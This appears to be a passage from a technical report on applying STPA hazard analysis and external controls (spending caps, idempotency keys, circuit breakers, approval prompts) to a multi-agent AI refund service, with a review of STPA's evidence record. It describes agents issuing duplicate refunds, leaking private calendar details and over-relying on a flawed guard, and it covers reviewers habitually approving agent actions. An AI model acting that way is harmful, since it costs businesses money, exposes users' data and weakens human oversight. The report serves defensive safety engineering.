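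An engineer might have predicted that "recovery key" would mislead a model, but other differences were harder to foresee. Luna chose correctly 39 of 40 times when the invalid key was labelled "not suggested for use", but only 25 of 40 times when it was labelled "not an endorsement". In one version of the test, swapping the names "key-A" and "key-B" raised correct retries from 7 to 15 out of 20. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time in the main wording test, so the weakness is specific to one model. The study covers only four simulated software tasks and wordings that the researchers chose, and it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen in real deployments.

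Analysts can test the model's behaviour in the situations that the loss scenarios describe, in place of the missing explanation. The tests should vary the wording, the order of the options and the names.

Testers also need to judge an agent's decision separately from its result. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that an agent can reach the right outcome by an unsafe route. Liu and colleagues therefore replayed each decision in three situations that would look identical to the agent: the original request had failed, was still running, or had succeeded without yet showing up. With the "Candidate recovery key" wording, 41 of the 120 replays ended correctly, but in 11 of those the model had retried with the invalid key, and the outcome was correct only because the original request had failed.

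The other substitute is to assume that the model may give any command its tools allow, in any context. An engineer can then design against a duplicate refund without knowing why the refund agent would issue one, because the payment service or the software in front of it can refuse the second payment. This works less well for decisions that no other part of the system can check. If a customer's angry email could be a refund request or only a complaint, the payment service can't check whether the refund agent interpreted it correctly.

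## Turning the findings into limits, delays and stops

A loss scenario is useful only if it leads to a design change. For each unsafe control action, the analysts first invert it into a constraint on the controller that gives the command. They then look for a rule that software outside the agent can enforce by checking each command before it reaches the service. The table shows the results for three entries on the invented returns service's list.

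| Unsafe control action | Constraint | Rule outside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The refund agent issues a refund when the payment service has already paid for that return. | The refund agent must not issue a refund for a return that the payment service has already paid. | Refuse any refund that would bring the total sent for an item above the amount owed. Count instructions that have had no reply. |
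| The message agent sends a customer's private information to someone else's address. | The message agent must not send a customer's private information to anyone else. | Take the address from the order and refuse any other. |
| The refund agent does not issue a refund that is due. | The refund agent must issue every refund by the promised date. | Alert staff to any accepted item that is still unpaid a day before that date. |

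The software should take the amount owed from the order and the warehouse's inspection. If it relied on the shared customer record, an agent's false entry there would pass the check. The rule for overdue refunds is weaker than the other two because when an agent never gives a command, the software has nothing to refuse and can only track the date and alert someone.

### Two rules for a calendar agent

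Doshi and colleagues apply the same steps to their calendar agent, which moved a meeting and told the user's coworkers about a medical appointment. Their first requirement is that notification emails contain only the essential details of an event, with no private information unless the user authorises it. Their second is that the agent promptly notify the other attendees whenever it updates an event. Software can't test for "private" or "promptly", so they restate both requirements.

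The privacy requirement becomes an information-flow rule. An event's details are private from anyone who isn't attending it, anything derived from private information is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. The user's coworker Bob attends the meeting but not the appointment, so the appointment's title can't go into an email to Bob. The software can apply this rule without detecting that the title refers to a disease, which a language model screening the email would have to infer.

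The notification requirement becomes an ordering rule that one email to every attendee must directly follow each update. This rule can conflict with the privacy rule. The agent chose 3 PM for the meeting because of the appointment, so the new time also derives from private information, and a literal reading of the privacy rule would block the email that the ordering rule requires. Doshi and colleagues let the user confirm privacy labels, which could resolve the conflict, but someone still has to decide that the agent may disclose a new time without the reason for it.

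Their four levels of enforcement differ in how much they leave to the agent. The last column applies them to the returns service.

| Level | Calendar agent | Returns service |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Private data going into an email | A refund above the amount owed |
| Require | One email to each attendee after an update | One email to the customer after a confirmed refund |
| Allow without asking | The first notification to each attendee | The first refund on an accepted item, up to $200 |
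| Ask a person | Whether an email may include private information | A refund above $200, or one whose earlier attempt had no clear outcome |

These rules need the labels that Doshi and colleagues propose adding to the Model Context Protocol. An event title, for example, could carry one label for confidentiality and another for whether it contains personal information, with the values "yes", "no" and "unsure". Software would block private data from any tool labelled as writing to the outside world, and would ask the user when a label is "unsure".

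### What the formal check proves

Doshi and colleagues wrote their formal model in Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic. The model contains steps, tools and labelled messages, along with a statement that is true whenever private data reaches a tool that shouldn't have it. With the rules in force, Alloy's analyser found no sequence of steps, up to a fixed length, that made the statement true. Blocking every email would also have prevented the leak, but the analyser confirmed that these rules still allowed useful sequences, such as creating an event, moving it and emailing the attendees.

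The proof covers only the model, with the given tools and up to the chosen length. It assumes the labels are correct, so if a tool wrongly marks the appointment's title "public", the leak happens even though the agent obeys every rule. Labels are also hard to maintain inside a real agent, because the outputs of several tools go into one context and nothing records which outputs influenced the language model's text. The cautious choice is to treat everything the agent writes after reading private data as private, but this would block many harmless emails. The check also cannot find a requirement that nobody wrote.

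### Request identifiers

The most direct remedy for the double refund is to attach an idempotency key, like those in Liu and colleagues' tests, to each payment instruction. Stripe saves its response to the first request with a given key and returns the same response to any repeat, without paying again (*Idempotent requests*, Stripe documentation).

In the original version of Li's six simulated services, only two of the eleven kinds of command that could cause duplicates accepted a key. When Li made all eleven accept keys, agents used them in 98% of episodes with a fault, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a delayed command caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". The retailer should therefore have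 the software outside the refund agent attach the key.

Giving each returned item its own idempotency key prevents both duplicate and missed refunds. If each task gets its own key, the coordinator agent can restart a return and cause a second payment under a new key. If each order gets one key, a customer who returns two $60 pairs a few hours apart will be paid only once, because Stripe would treat the second refund as a repeat and return the saved success message. The refund agent would then report a payment that never happened.

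Keys also expire. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* says that the older version of its interface keeps them for at least 24 hours, after which the same key can start a new payment. Stripe tells customers to stop retrying at that point and check its records to find out what happened. The same advice applies to some server errors, because Stripe saves the error with the key, and a retry may return that error even if the payment went through.

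Some services don't accept keys. For actions such as charging a card, AWS advises developers to run the step at most once, with retries disabled. This prevents a double payment, but if the instruction is lost, the payment is never made. Agents can also wait before retrying. In Li's tests, a two-minute wait worked almost perfectly when commands were never more than 90 seconds late. When delays ranged up to two hours, agents that allowed an hour completed the task without duplicates in only 84% of episodes, and an episode took 50 minutes on average.

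### Limits on spending and retries

A spending limit caps how much money can leave, whatever the cause. The retailer normally refunds about $10,000 an hour, so it might set an hourly cap of $12,000. If every refund went out twice, spending would reach the cap after 36 minutes, with $6,000 lost, and no customer could get a refund for the rest of the hour. On a day with three times the usual returns, the cap would stop legitimate refunds after 24 minutes. Raising it to $36,000 for the holidays would solve that, but if someone forgot to lower it afterwards, it would be too high to catch the double payments.

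What the limit counts matters as much as its size. If it counted only confirmed payments, it would miss any payment whose confirmation was lost. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets for model use, tested a gateway with a related weakness. The cost of a call is available to the gateway only after the call returns, so the gateway can refuse only the next one. The retailer's software should reserve the money before it passes on a payment instruction and release it only if the payment service confirms a rejection.

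Retries need their own limit. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, generally recommends retrying in only one layer of a system. It also describes a token bucket, in which each retry uses a token and new tokens arrive at a fixed rate. Suppose the refund agent starts with ten tokens and gains six an hour. During an hour of lost replies, it could send at most 16 retries, which would cost $960 instead of $10,000. But if the instructions were being lost instead of the replies, about 150 customers would go unpaid until someone investigated.

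Hidden retries warrant particular scrutiny. When Li added software that automatically resent failed commands, the share of episodes that succeeded without a duplicate fell from 72% to 50%, because the software sent the second command before the model received an error.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is software that stops all calls to a service once failures reach a threshold. If the retailer's breaker tripped after five missing replies in a row, and the refund agent handled one return at a time, only two duplicate refunds would go out, at a cost of $120.

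Brooker (2022) points out in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* that large services usually fail in part. In his example, a database is split alphabetically, and one overloaded section fails for some customers while the other sections work normally. A circuit breaker has to treat the whole database as either working or broken. The retailer would face the same problem if replies went missing only for customers of one bank, who account for a tenth of refunds. Five missing replies in a row would be unlikely, so the breaker would probably stay closed and let through about 17 duplicate refunds an hour. A more sensitive breaker would also stop the other 90% of refunds.

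Amazon Builders' Library adds that breakers are hard to test and can delay recovery, and it favors token buckets for limiting retries. But AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* recommends that administrators be able to force a breaker open or closed. In the returns service, the supervisor could then cut off payments without relying on the agents to obey a pause.

### Holds and compensating actions

A hold on refunds needs an alert, as Google's quota outage showed. While the retailer holds refunds for 90 minutes, software should compare the instructions for each item and alert the supervisor to any item that has two instructions. The message agent must also wait until the hold ends, or it will announce refunds that the supervisor then cancels.

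*Cordon* (2026) builds a similar delay into a design for agents in general. It holds outside effects until software has checked the whole task against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy. Once an effect has been released, the design can only record it or try to compensate for it.

Sagas, which database researchers introduced in 1987 for long tasks, pair each step with a compensating action that reverses it. If the fourth step fails, the system reverses the third, the second and the first, in that order. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts this to agents. In its travel example, the system books two flights, two hotels and a train, and the compensating action for each booking is to cancel it. A graph of dependencies shows which bookings a failure affects, and a permanent log records what the agents have already done.

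The log addresses a real weakness that appeared in one planning problem. A traffic alert arrived at 1 PM, and DeepSeek R1 responded with a new plan that sent a driver to the airport, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. Chang and Geng conclude that only SagaLLM handled the alert correctly, but they also describe the plan from OpenAI's o1 as feasible. They compared sample schedules from March 2025 rather than success rates and made no real bookings, so the paper offers little evidence about payments.

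In the returns service, compensation works for stock because the stock agent can take an item off sale again, unless someone has bought it. To compensate for an extra refund, the retailer asks the customer to send the money back. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that a compensating action needs its own permissions and can itself fail. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) says that compensation becomes harder when several agents act at once, because reversing one agent's work may disturb another's. The retailer should therefore schedule irreversible actions last.

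### Checking the pause for new hazards

Every remedy adds commands that can also be unsafe. For example, about 17 requests are in progress at any moment, so a "pause deployment" command would interrupt returns at different stages.

| State of the return when the pause arrives | What could go wrong | Added rule |
|---|---|---|
| The refund agent has sent the instruction but has no reply. | The agent resumes with old information and pays again (H-1). | Keep recording replies during the pause, and look up the payment before resuming. |
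| The refund is due but the agent hasn't sent it. | The promised date passes (H-2). | Show the supervisor which refunds will fall due. |
| The customer has the money but no email. | The customer asks again, which opens a second request (H-1). | Let the message agent announce confirmed refunds. |
| The refund is complete but the shoes are still on hold. | The stock on sale is wrong (H-4). | List the item for staff to release. |

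Using the pause and the request keys together also creates a risk that neither creates alone. If the pause lasts more than 24 hours, the payment service may have deleted the keys, and retrying an earlier refund could pay it twice. The retailer also needs a rule that nobody may resend a refund from before a long pause until staff have checked the payment service's records.

In Li's study, a safeguard against duplicates increased them when commands were delayed. Li gave GPT-6 Sol a guard that was supposed to check for an earlier success before any identical retry. In cases with a delayed command, the guard raised duplicates from 50% to 71%, while the share the model referred to a person fell from 12% to 3%. The guard couldn't detect a command that was still on its way, but the model relied on it anyway.

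### The limits of human approval

Lowering the $200 threshold far enough to catch a $60 duplicate would send most of the 167 refunds an hour to a supervisor who can decide only 30 an hour.

More staff would help only if they kept paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts from its coding agent. In a controlled study, a research vendor showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each in the middle of a coding session, and only 13.6% blocked it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing prompts with that check. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, but that doesn't easily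 explain why the rate fell during a session.

Users reject 39% of the same agent's plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Some probably reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but people may also think harder about a few large questions than about many small ones.

The wording of an approval prompt matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. A prompt that reads "Issue refund, $60" also leaves out the effect. The supervisor could judge "This customer has already received the $60 owed. Pay another $60?" much more easily.

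Rules that users write themselves may not be a good substitute for approval prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared the two, and in its initial sample of 94 participants, the users' rules blocked 25 percentage points less of the agents' overreach. The study did not test rules derived from a hazard analysis, which at least start from a list of losses.

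The retailer should ask its supervisor only about cases that software can't settle, such as a refund with an unknown outcome. If replies go missing from one payment in 10,000, the supervisor will see such a case every two or three days. During an outage there could be 167 in an hour, so the software should stop payments and ask one question about the whole batch. The retailer should also check long runs of approvals. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by agents and found that, among those whose approval rate changed noticeably, 65% became more lenient. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that reviewers not benefit from what they approve, which would rule out paying the supervisor by the number of cases closed.

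### A safety supervisor for warehouse robots

Amazon Robotics has proposed a more elaborate outside check, which Negri presented at an MIT workshop in March (*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, 2026). The robots carry goods through warehouses where people also work, and use a machine-learning model to interpret their sensors. STPA identified nine unsafe control actions and led to eight safety requirements. In one scenario, 50 robots share a system designed for 20. The system's delay grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds, and a stop command arrives too late even though no part has failed.

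The proposed Runtime Safety Supervisor is software that sits between the human operator and the robot's navigation. One part monitors the sensors and checks for unfamiliar inputs, another predicts where the robot is heading, and a third selects a response. The original design could only let the robot continue or make an emergency stop, but the new one can also slow the robot or change its mode.

It also deals with lost commands. In another scenario, radio interference blocks an emergency stop and the robot keeps moving. Under the new design, the robot must acknowledge a safety command within 10 milliseconds. If it doesn't, the supervisor resends the command up to three times. The retailer could treat its pause the same way and force the circuit breaker open if an agent doesn't confirm that it has stopped.

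Negri links every requirement back to a loss, but such links don't prove that a requirement is sufficient. One unsafe action is a robot failing to slow down when a person is within two metres. The requirement meant to address it applies only when the sensors degrade or the inputs look unfamiliar. None of the eight requirements tells a robot to slow down near a person in normal operation, although one of the system-level constraints does.

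The slides describe the supervisor as meeting all eight requirements, but these are design targets. In March 2026, the analysis, design and simulation were still in progress, and Amazon had not yet scheduled a 30-day pilot with 10 robots or a six-month trial with 120.

### Testing each constraint with injected faults

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many of the faults behind a cascade are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Engineers therefore use fault injection, which means deliberately losing, delaying, duplicating or corrupting messages. Doing this in live systems is called chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the practice to Netflix's Simian Army and applies the idea to language-model agents. The retailer should begin with a simulated payment service, since a failed test on the live one would send out real money.

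| Constraint | Injected fault | Result that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Never pay more than the retailer owes | Lose the reply after a payment; deliver one instruction twice | One $60 payment |
| Pay by the promised date | Lose the instruction before it arrives | One $60 payment, on time |
| Tell staff about held duplicates | Create two refund instructions for one item | An alert that leaves time to cancel |
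| Stop payments after a pause | Lose the pause command to one agent | No payments after the set limit, and a list of interrupted returns |

The first two rows belong together because a lost reply and a lost instruction look the same to the refund agent. An agent that never retries would pass the first test and fail the second. Li paired the study's faults this way. As in that study, the retailer should judge each test by a ledger of what the service did, not by the agent's report.

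Testers also need to check the agent and the software around it separately. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) fixes the model's proposed actions in advance, so any difference in the results comes from the software that carries them out. The retailer could use a script to send every unsafe command on its list, including ones the refund agent would rarely give, and check that the software refuses them. It would then repeat the tests many times with the real agents, since a model may respond differently to the same fault each time.

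The retailer can also test its engineers the way *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) tests a diagnosis method. The paper injects faults into five agent systems, removes the labels from the records and checks whether the method can identify what went wrong and where. If the engineers can't find a planted fault in their own records, the supervisor is unlikely to find a real one in 20 minutes.

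## Weighing the record of STPA in software, automation and machine learning

Fault injection tests the retailer's safeguards only against the faults STPA put on its list, so the retailer has to judge partly from STPA's record elsewhere whether those are the right faults.

The evidence for STPA varies widely in strength. In some cases, analysts found a flaw before it had caused any incident. In others, they applied STPA to a system that had already had an incident and checked whether the analysis found the cause. Many published analyses are only demonstrations, in which analysts list unsafe actions for a system and no later event confirms or refutes the list.

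Companies want STPA to find flaws before they cause incidents, but these findings are hard to verify because once engineers fix a flaw, nobody learns whether it would have caused one. When STPA is applied to a past incident, the outcome is certain, but an analyst who has read the accident report knows which feedback to question. Withholding the report removes most of that advantage, so a well-run blind test is probably better evidence than an ordinary retrospective or a prediction that nobody could check. A demonstration shows only that people can apply STPA to a certain kind of system.

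### Google's programme

Much of the evidence on software comes from Google, which first used STPA in 2020. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* reports that in a 2021 pilot there, two engineers working part-time for five months produced findings that would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. Tim Falzone and John Thomas wrote up the pilot.

This figure is stronger evidence if the engineers recorded their findings before the four incidents happened, because the findings were then real predictions. If someone matched the findings to incidents that Google already knew about, the figure is a judgement made in hindsight. Either way, it depends on the assumption that someone would have acted on the findings in time.

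Google has described one later case in much more detail, the analysis of the system that copies road closures onto Google Maps. In *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, an episode of Google's reliability podcast The Prodcast, Klein recalls that the design looked simple and everyone who reviewed it approved. He asked the developers for an hour and a half to try STPA, and they found about three gaps. The developers then asked for another session. Five engineers eventually spent a total of about 27 hours finding and fixing seven design flaws. The fixes only required rewriting the design document because nobody had built the system yet. Klein and colleagues estimate that dealing with the defects in production would have taken months.

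This case allows a comparison between STPA and ordinary review, which had passed the same design. But five engineers who spend another 27 hours on a design will probably find something with any organised method, and later testing might have caught some of the seven flaws anyway. A fairer comparison would give a second team the same design and 27 hours to analyse it with a different method or just a checklist.

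Klein and colleagues also present the missing road closure as an incident that "never happened" because STPA caught its cause. The flaw was real, because requests to add a closure sometimes fail and the design had no way to detect this. But we can only guess whether a failed request would have involved a closure that mattered, such as one for a parade across Brooklyn.

| What Google analysed | Effort | Reported result |
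|---|---|---|
| The 2021 pilot | Two engineers, part-time for five months | Findings that would likely have prevented at least four major incidents |
| Road closures on Google Maps | About 27 hours among five engineers | Seven design flaws, fixed before anyone built the system |
| Some of its most complex systems, by late 2024 | Engineer-weeks per analysis | Hundreds of scenarios in all |
| A staff training programme, 2025 | About 50 hours | Proposals for better support from leaders and better status updates |

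The hundreds of scenarios come from Falzone and Sloss, who say engineers found them before any outage and dealt with them through a mix of quick patches and planned work. The number is hard to interpret because one design flaw can produce a dozen scenarios, and Falzone and Sloss mention "a wide range of impacts" without saying how many were serious. They also don't count the outages that STPA missed. Suppose the systems that Google analysed later had ten outages. Listing hundreds of scenarios would have been worth the effort if they included the causes of nine, but if they included the cause of only one, most of that work would have gone into the wrong problems.

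The 50-hour analysis, described in *STPA for program management* (Ram and Holthaus, 2025), examined a programme that selects training material on generative AI for Google's staff, rather than outages. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months. They found that some divisions took little part in the programme, and proposed stronger support from leaders and better status updates for them. Ram and Holthaus describe the analysis as accurate but not exhaustive. It shows that people with little time can get useful results from STPA, but its control structure consisted of teams and managers, so it is a poor guide to how long an analysis of four agents and a payment service would take.

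Google also rarely finishes an analysis. According to Klein, his colleagues usually stop after about 20% of a full STPA because they have already found so much. The seven flaws in the road-closure system came from about a fifth of its control structure. The whole structure probably had fewer than five times as many, because analysts tend to start where they expect trouble, but nobody analyzed the rest to find out.

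Snover, a senior engineer at Google, defends this in The Prodcast. He considers the original method absolutist because it expects engineers to solve every problem they find. That suits a nuclear plant, but he thinks commercial software needs something cheaper. Klein's team therefore ranks loss scenarios by how many ways each could occur and, more importantly, by how much it would cost to prevent. Google's results are thus evidence for partial STPA with an experienced guide, but not for the stronger claim, made in Klein and colleagues' slides, that the method yields a comprehensive list of the ways a system can have a loss.

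Nearly all of these figures come from people who run or teach the programme. Klein says he used to be an "STPA hater", which suggests that the results persuaded at least one sceptic, though people who remained sceptical are less likely to appear on a podcast about STPA. Interest inside the company also has limits. Holthaus reports that the first three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of those who registered came.

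When Holthaus and his colleagues introduce STPA to a new team, they frequently find missing or inadequate feedback, and Snover names broken feedback as the most common problem. Holthaus's group has also analysed several Google outages in which people received wrong information or none, much as in the quota incident of 2021. The predictions and the outages therefore agree about where Google's systems are weak. Some of this agreement would be expected even if feedback were not a particular weakness, because the same group produced both the predictions and the outage analyses, and STPA directs analysts to look at feedback. Still, it is easy to check after an outage whether a person received an alert.

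### Blind tests in nuclear control and aviation

Some nuclear reactors rely on a pump driven by a steam turbine to force cooling water into the core in an emergency. Thomas (2018), in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, told the US nuclear regulator about a real event in which the controller of such a pump let the turbine run too fast, although no component had failed. The order to start arrived while the steam valve was shut, but the signal that enabled the controller apparently came only when the valve was 17% open. By then, steam was presumably already driving the turbine with nothing to regulate it.

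Thomas describes a blind test in which STPA identified this problem. The analysis listed the command "increase governor valve position" as unsafe when the turbine is already spinning too fast. It then listed reasons the controller might give that command, including an enabling signal that comes late because the switch on the steam valve is set too high. That explanation is specific enough for an engineer to act on, and it closely matches the event.

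The same slide lists 14 possible feedback problems behind that one command, among them a corrupted signal, a failed sensor and the wrong kind of fluid in the pipe. A long enough list will include the real cause of almost any event. Thomas's slides don't give the number of causes the whole analysis listed, how many of them were false leads, or what the analysts had been told about the system, so a reader can't judge how impressive the match is. An engineer could still check 14 causes in a few days, which is much better than finding the problem only when the turbine overspeeds.

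Other work in the nuclear industry has been less favourable to STPA as a method on its own. At a meeting with the US nuclear regulator (NRC), Ray Torok, Bruce Geddes and Dave Blanchard presented a comparison of six hazard analysis methods for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). The main methods were STPA, two forms of FMEA, and event trees, which are diagrams of what might follow from an initial fault. They concluded that no single method was sufficient. This agrees with the car-braking study, where STPA and FMEA each found hazards that the other missed.

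*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a larger test. Specialists from the US, European and Brazilian aviation regulators, the UN's civil aviation organisation and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real systems that other teams had already taken through the standard safety process. The systems were already in use, and operators had discovered flaws in them or had safety-related events. Neither the original teams nor the specialists knew about these problems when they did their analyses. The organisers revealed the problems afterwards and compared them with both sets of results.

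This study is much better designed than most in the record. It uses real systems, compares STPA with the standard process, and checks both against what went wrong in service. Its participants should also be credible to a sceptic, since more than 80% had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment. They concluded that STPA had let them find real flaws in requirements, human interactions and design that the earlier teams had overlooked.

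Several features of the project weaken that conclusion. Thomas and Van Houdt's summary reports participants' judgements from surveys and interviews rather than a count of flaws found and missed. Every comparison also involved a system with a known flaw, so the exercise couldn't measure how often STPA wrongly reports flaws in a sound design. Participants who knew they were taking part in an evaluation may well have guessed that there was a flaw to find, a hint the original teams didn't have. Thomas co-wrote the standard handbook on STPA, and Van Houdt was one of the project's two sponsors at the US Federal Aviation Administration.

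Most participants also believed that STPA would have caught the automation and human-factors problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice. They formed this opinion in hindsight, when the aircraft's problems were already widely known in aviation. The report also mentions regulators and industry groups that used STPA to identify weaknesses in the 737 MAX, in some cases before they received the accident investigations' findings. That is somewhat better evidence, although an analyst who starts after a crash already knows which aircraft to examine.

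Participants in the project also gave one reason why better evidence is scarce. A manufacturer that finds new weaknesses with a new method has little reason to tell its regulator, because doing so could delay certification and draw extra scrutiny to the aircraft. Companies may therefore be keeping some of STPA's successes private. They have even less reason to publicise an analysis that took months and missed the flaw that later caused an incident, so the published record could either understate or overstate how well STPA works.

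The nuclear industry's adoption of STPA gives the method a little indirect support. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2021), a draft from the industry's trade body, builds its procedure around STPA and notes that NuScale Power used the method on the protection system for its small reactor. An NRC document suggests that the agency could use STPA to simplify its own guidance on digital controls. Organisations seldom adopt a method they think is useless, but they also choose methods because the paperwork fits the regulations, an advantage of STPA that the NRC document mentions.

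### Missiles, drones and robotaxis

The most expensive response to an STPA finding on record may be a six-month delay in deploying the US missile defence system. Kim describes the case in slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, citing a 2006 paper by Pereira and colleagues. The system had already been through standard hazard analyses when two people spent three months on an STPA. They found so many flaws that the government delayed deployment to fix them.

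No incident confirmed those flaws, but a six-month delay to a weapons programme is expensive, and the people responsible were unlikely to have accepted it for problems they thought were imaginary. In that respect, the delay is stronger evidence than a count of scenarios, which is easy to inflate. However, this is a single second-hand account from twenty years ago, and an analysis that caused no delay would not have been published.

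The US Air Force has since applied STPA to an aircraft controlled by machine learning. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes preparations for a July 2023 flight of the XQ-58A drone. The flight was the first test in which learned agents controlled a drone in the military's largest size class. The agents were neural networks that had learned to fly by trial and error. They chose each action based on the aircraft's state, its safety limits and the objects around it, and were much narrower than language models that plan and call tools. The team carried out its STPA before the flight, so the analysis did not benefit from hindsight.

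Even so, a flight test provides little evidence about the quality of the analysis. If the flight goes well, the analysts may have removed every serious hazard, there may have been few to begin with, or the drone may not have met the conditions that would have exposed one. A test team also keeps its aircraft within limits where the worst scenarios are unlikely. The retailer would have the same problem interpreting a first week without incidents.

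A fleet of self-driving taxis is closer in structure to the returns service, because many copies of the same controller depend on services that their operator doesn't own. In December 2025, a power cut and a wireless disruption in San Francisco stopped a fleet of Waymo robotaxis, which blocked traffic at several intersections. *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control of Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Pimentel and Guska, 2026) starts from this event and applies STPA to a fleet whose cars request advice from remote operators.

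Their loss scenarios include a power cut, a wireless outage, slow communications, stationary vehicles and overloaded remote operators. Several of these came from the blackout, so their inclusion shows that STPA can describe such an event, but not whether an analyst would have foreseen it. One stranded car takes a minute of an operator's time, but when the whole fleet loses its traffic lights, every car needs that minute at once. The retailer's supervisor would be overloaded in the same way if payment replies stopped arriving for every customer.

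Pimentel and Guska extended the method in two ways. They added "inadequate control actions" to cover commands that cause congestion or poor service without endangering anyone. They also made visual monitoring, by the cars' own cameras or by operators watching the camera feeds, an explicit kind of feedback. The first change would suit the retailer, whose losses are mostly financial. Their model also separates the fleet, which the operator controls, from the rest of the intersection, which it can only watch. That separation would suit the retailer too, because its payment service belongs to someone else. The first unsafe control action they list, "timid driving behavior", doesn't include a context, which the handbook requires. An engineer would need that context, because caution is safe for one car at a junction with working lights but a problem when thirty cars show it at one where the lights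 are out. Their main remedy, rules by which the cars would negotiate with one another, is still an idea.

### Machine-learning systems

Studies of STPA on machine learning are mostly demonstrations. *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) describes how the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space programmes, tried the method on two systems. One of them searches the weekly reports of the corporation's managers for risks that affect several customers. Its first language model flags paragraphs with a negative tone. A second compares the flagged paragraphs across customers, and a person reviews any pair with a similarity of 65% or more.

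The analysts drew 13 control structures and reported 69 loss scenarios for unsafe control actions, another 86 for commands that go astray or have the wrong effect, and more than 100 mitigations. These totals are a poor measure of how many problems the system had, since 39 scenarios came from applying the same template to every control structure. The template has one scenario for a flawed algorithm, one for bad input from another controller and one for a controller failure. The analysts' breakdown of the 69 scenarios also adds up to 83 (39, 19 and 25), perhaps because some belong to more than one group.

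Another weakness of Crombie and Byrne's list of hazards is that it includes "backdoor malware in open-source NLP models" and a model with flawed logic. Both are component faults, so they are possible causes of hazards rather than hazards themselves. Neither entry would help an analyst identify the case where a manager describes bad news in cheerful language and a model that works perfectly misses a serious risk as a result. The analysts did list a similar case, managers who don't record negative items, so the misplaced entries may have done little harm here.

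Their other system existed only as a concept. A neural network would pick out faint objects in infrared images of space, while separate monitors checked its inputs and outputs for anything unusual. One useful early result was that the developers would need tools to interpret the monitors' statistics. A monitor whose output nobody can interpret provides no feedback, so this is the same kind of gap that Google's analysts keep finding. Crombie and Byrne conclude that STPA is effective at finding issues during concept development, but a conceptual system has no operating record to test that against.

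Barrett and colleagues studied how people lose control of AI systems and tried out their framework on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They work with the simplest kind of control system and consider its operation but not its training or development. They leave for later work systems with several AI agents, systems that modify themselves, and controllers that are part human and part AI. The last exclusion matters to the retailer because, when a refund exceeds $200, the refund agent assembles the case and the supervisor approves it, so the decision belongs partly to each of them. Barrett and colleagues call it an open question whether the framework could apply to AI with general abilities at or above human level, and they say that no evidence on this could exist yet.

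The evidence for STPA is weaker for systems that more closely resemble the returns service. The best tests involve aircraft and a reactor pump, Google's results involve conventional software, and the studies of language models report no outcomes.

Some of the stronger evidence should carry over to AI agents. A payment reply that never arrives is the same flaw whether an ordinary program or a language model is waiting for it, and Google's analysts have repeatedly found such flaws on paper. The evidence is less likely to apply to scenarios in which the model itself makes a bad decision. An analyst who knows turbines can list what might delay a valve's signal, but few people would have guessed that the label "Candidate recovery key" would lead a model to retry with the wrong key. For these scenarios, the retailer should rely more on tests and on limits enforced outside the model than on the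 analysts' foresight.

### Comparing predictions with later incidents

A direct test of STPA for agents would compare the unsafe actions that analysts listed before launch with the incidents that followed. None of the studies of language-model agents described so far makes this comparison. The three-method study of a coding agent had no operational data, and the calendar agent's rules existed only in a formal model. The aviation project comes closest, but its teams analysed systems already in service.

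Google could probably run such a study from its own files, since it writes detailed reports after outages and its analyses go back years. Ruben Barroso, one of the engineers behind the talk by Klein and colleagues, has spent five years applying methods that include STPA and its counterpart for past accidents. Someone outside the programme could collect every outage report written after Google analysed the system involved, and check whether the analysis had already identified the cause. This would take perhaps a few weeks and produce the number that Falzone and Sloss leave out.

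A retailer with a new deployment would have to plan the comparison before launch. First, the analysts date their list and stop editing it. The retailer then records every incident for a fixed period, and people who had no part in the analysis decide which incidents the list predicted:

share predicted = incidents that match an entry on the list ÷ all incidents

The judges need a strict rule for what counts as a match, because a vague entry such as "The refund agent issues a refund when it should not" would match every overpayment the retailer makes. A reasonable rule is to count an entry only if an engineer could have used it to prevent that particular incident. The retailer should also report how many entries matched no incident, since otherwise the analysts could raise their score by listing more.

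Finding all the incidents is hard because some, like the double refund, leave no error message. If staff learn of incidents only through alerts, and set up alerts only for the dangers on the list, they will mostly notice incidents the analysts predicted. The method would then score well because nobody noticed the incidents it missed. To avoid this, someone has to compare a random sample of returns with the payment service's ledger, the warehouse's stock and the emails customers received.

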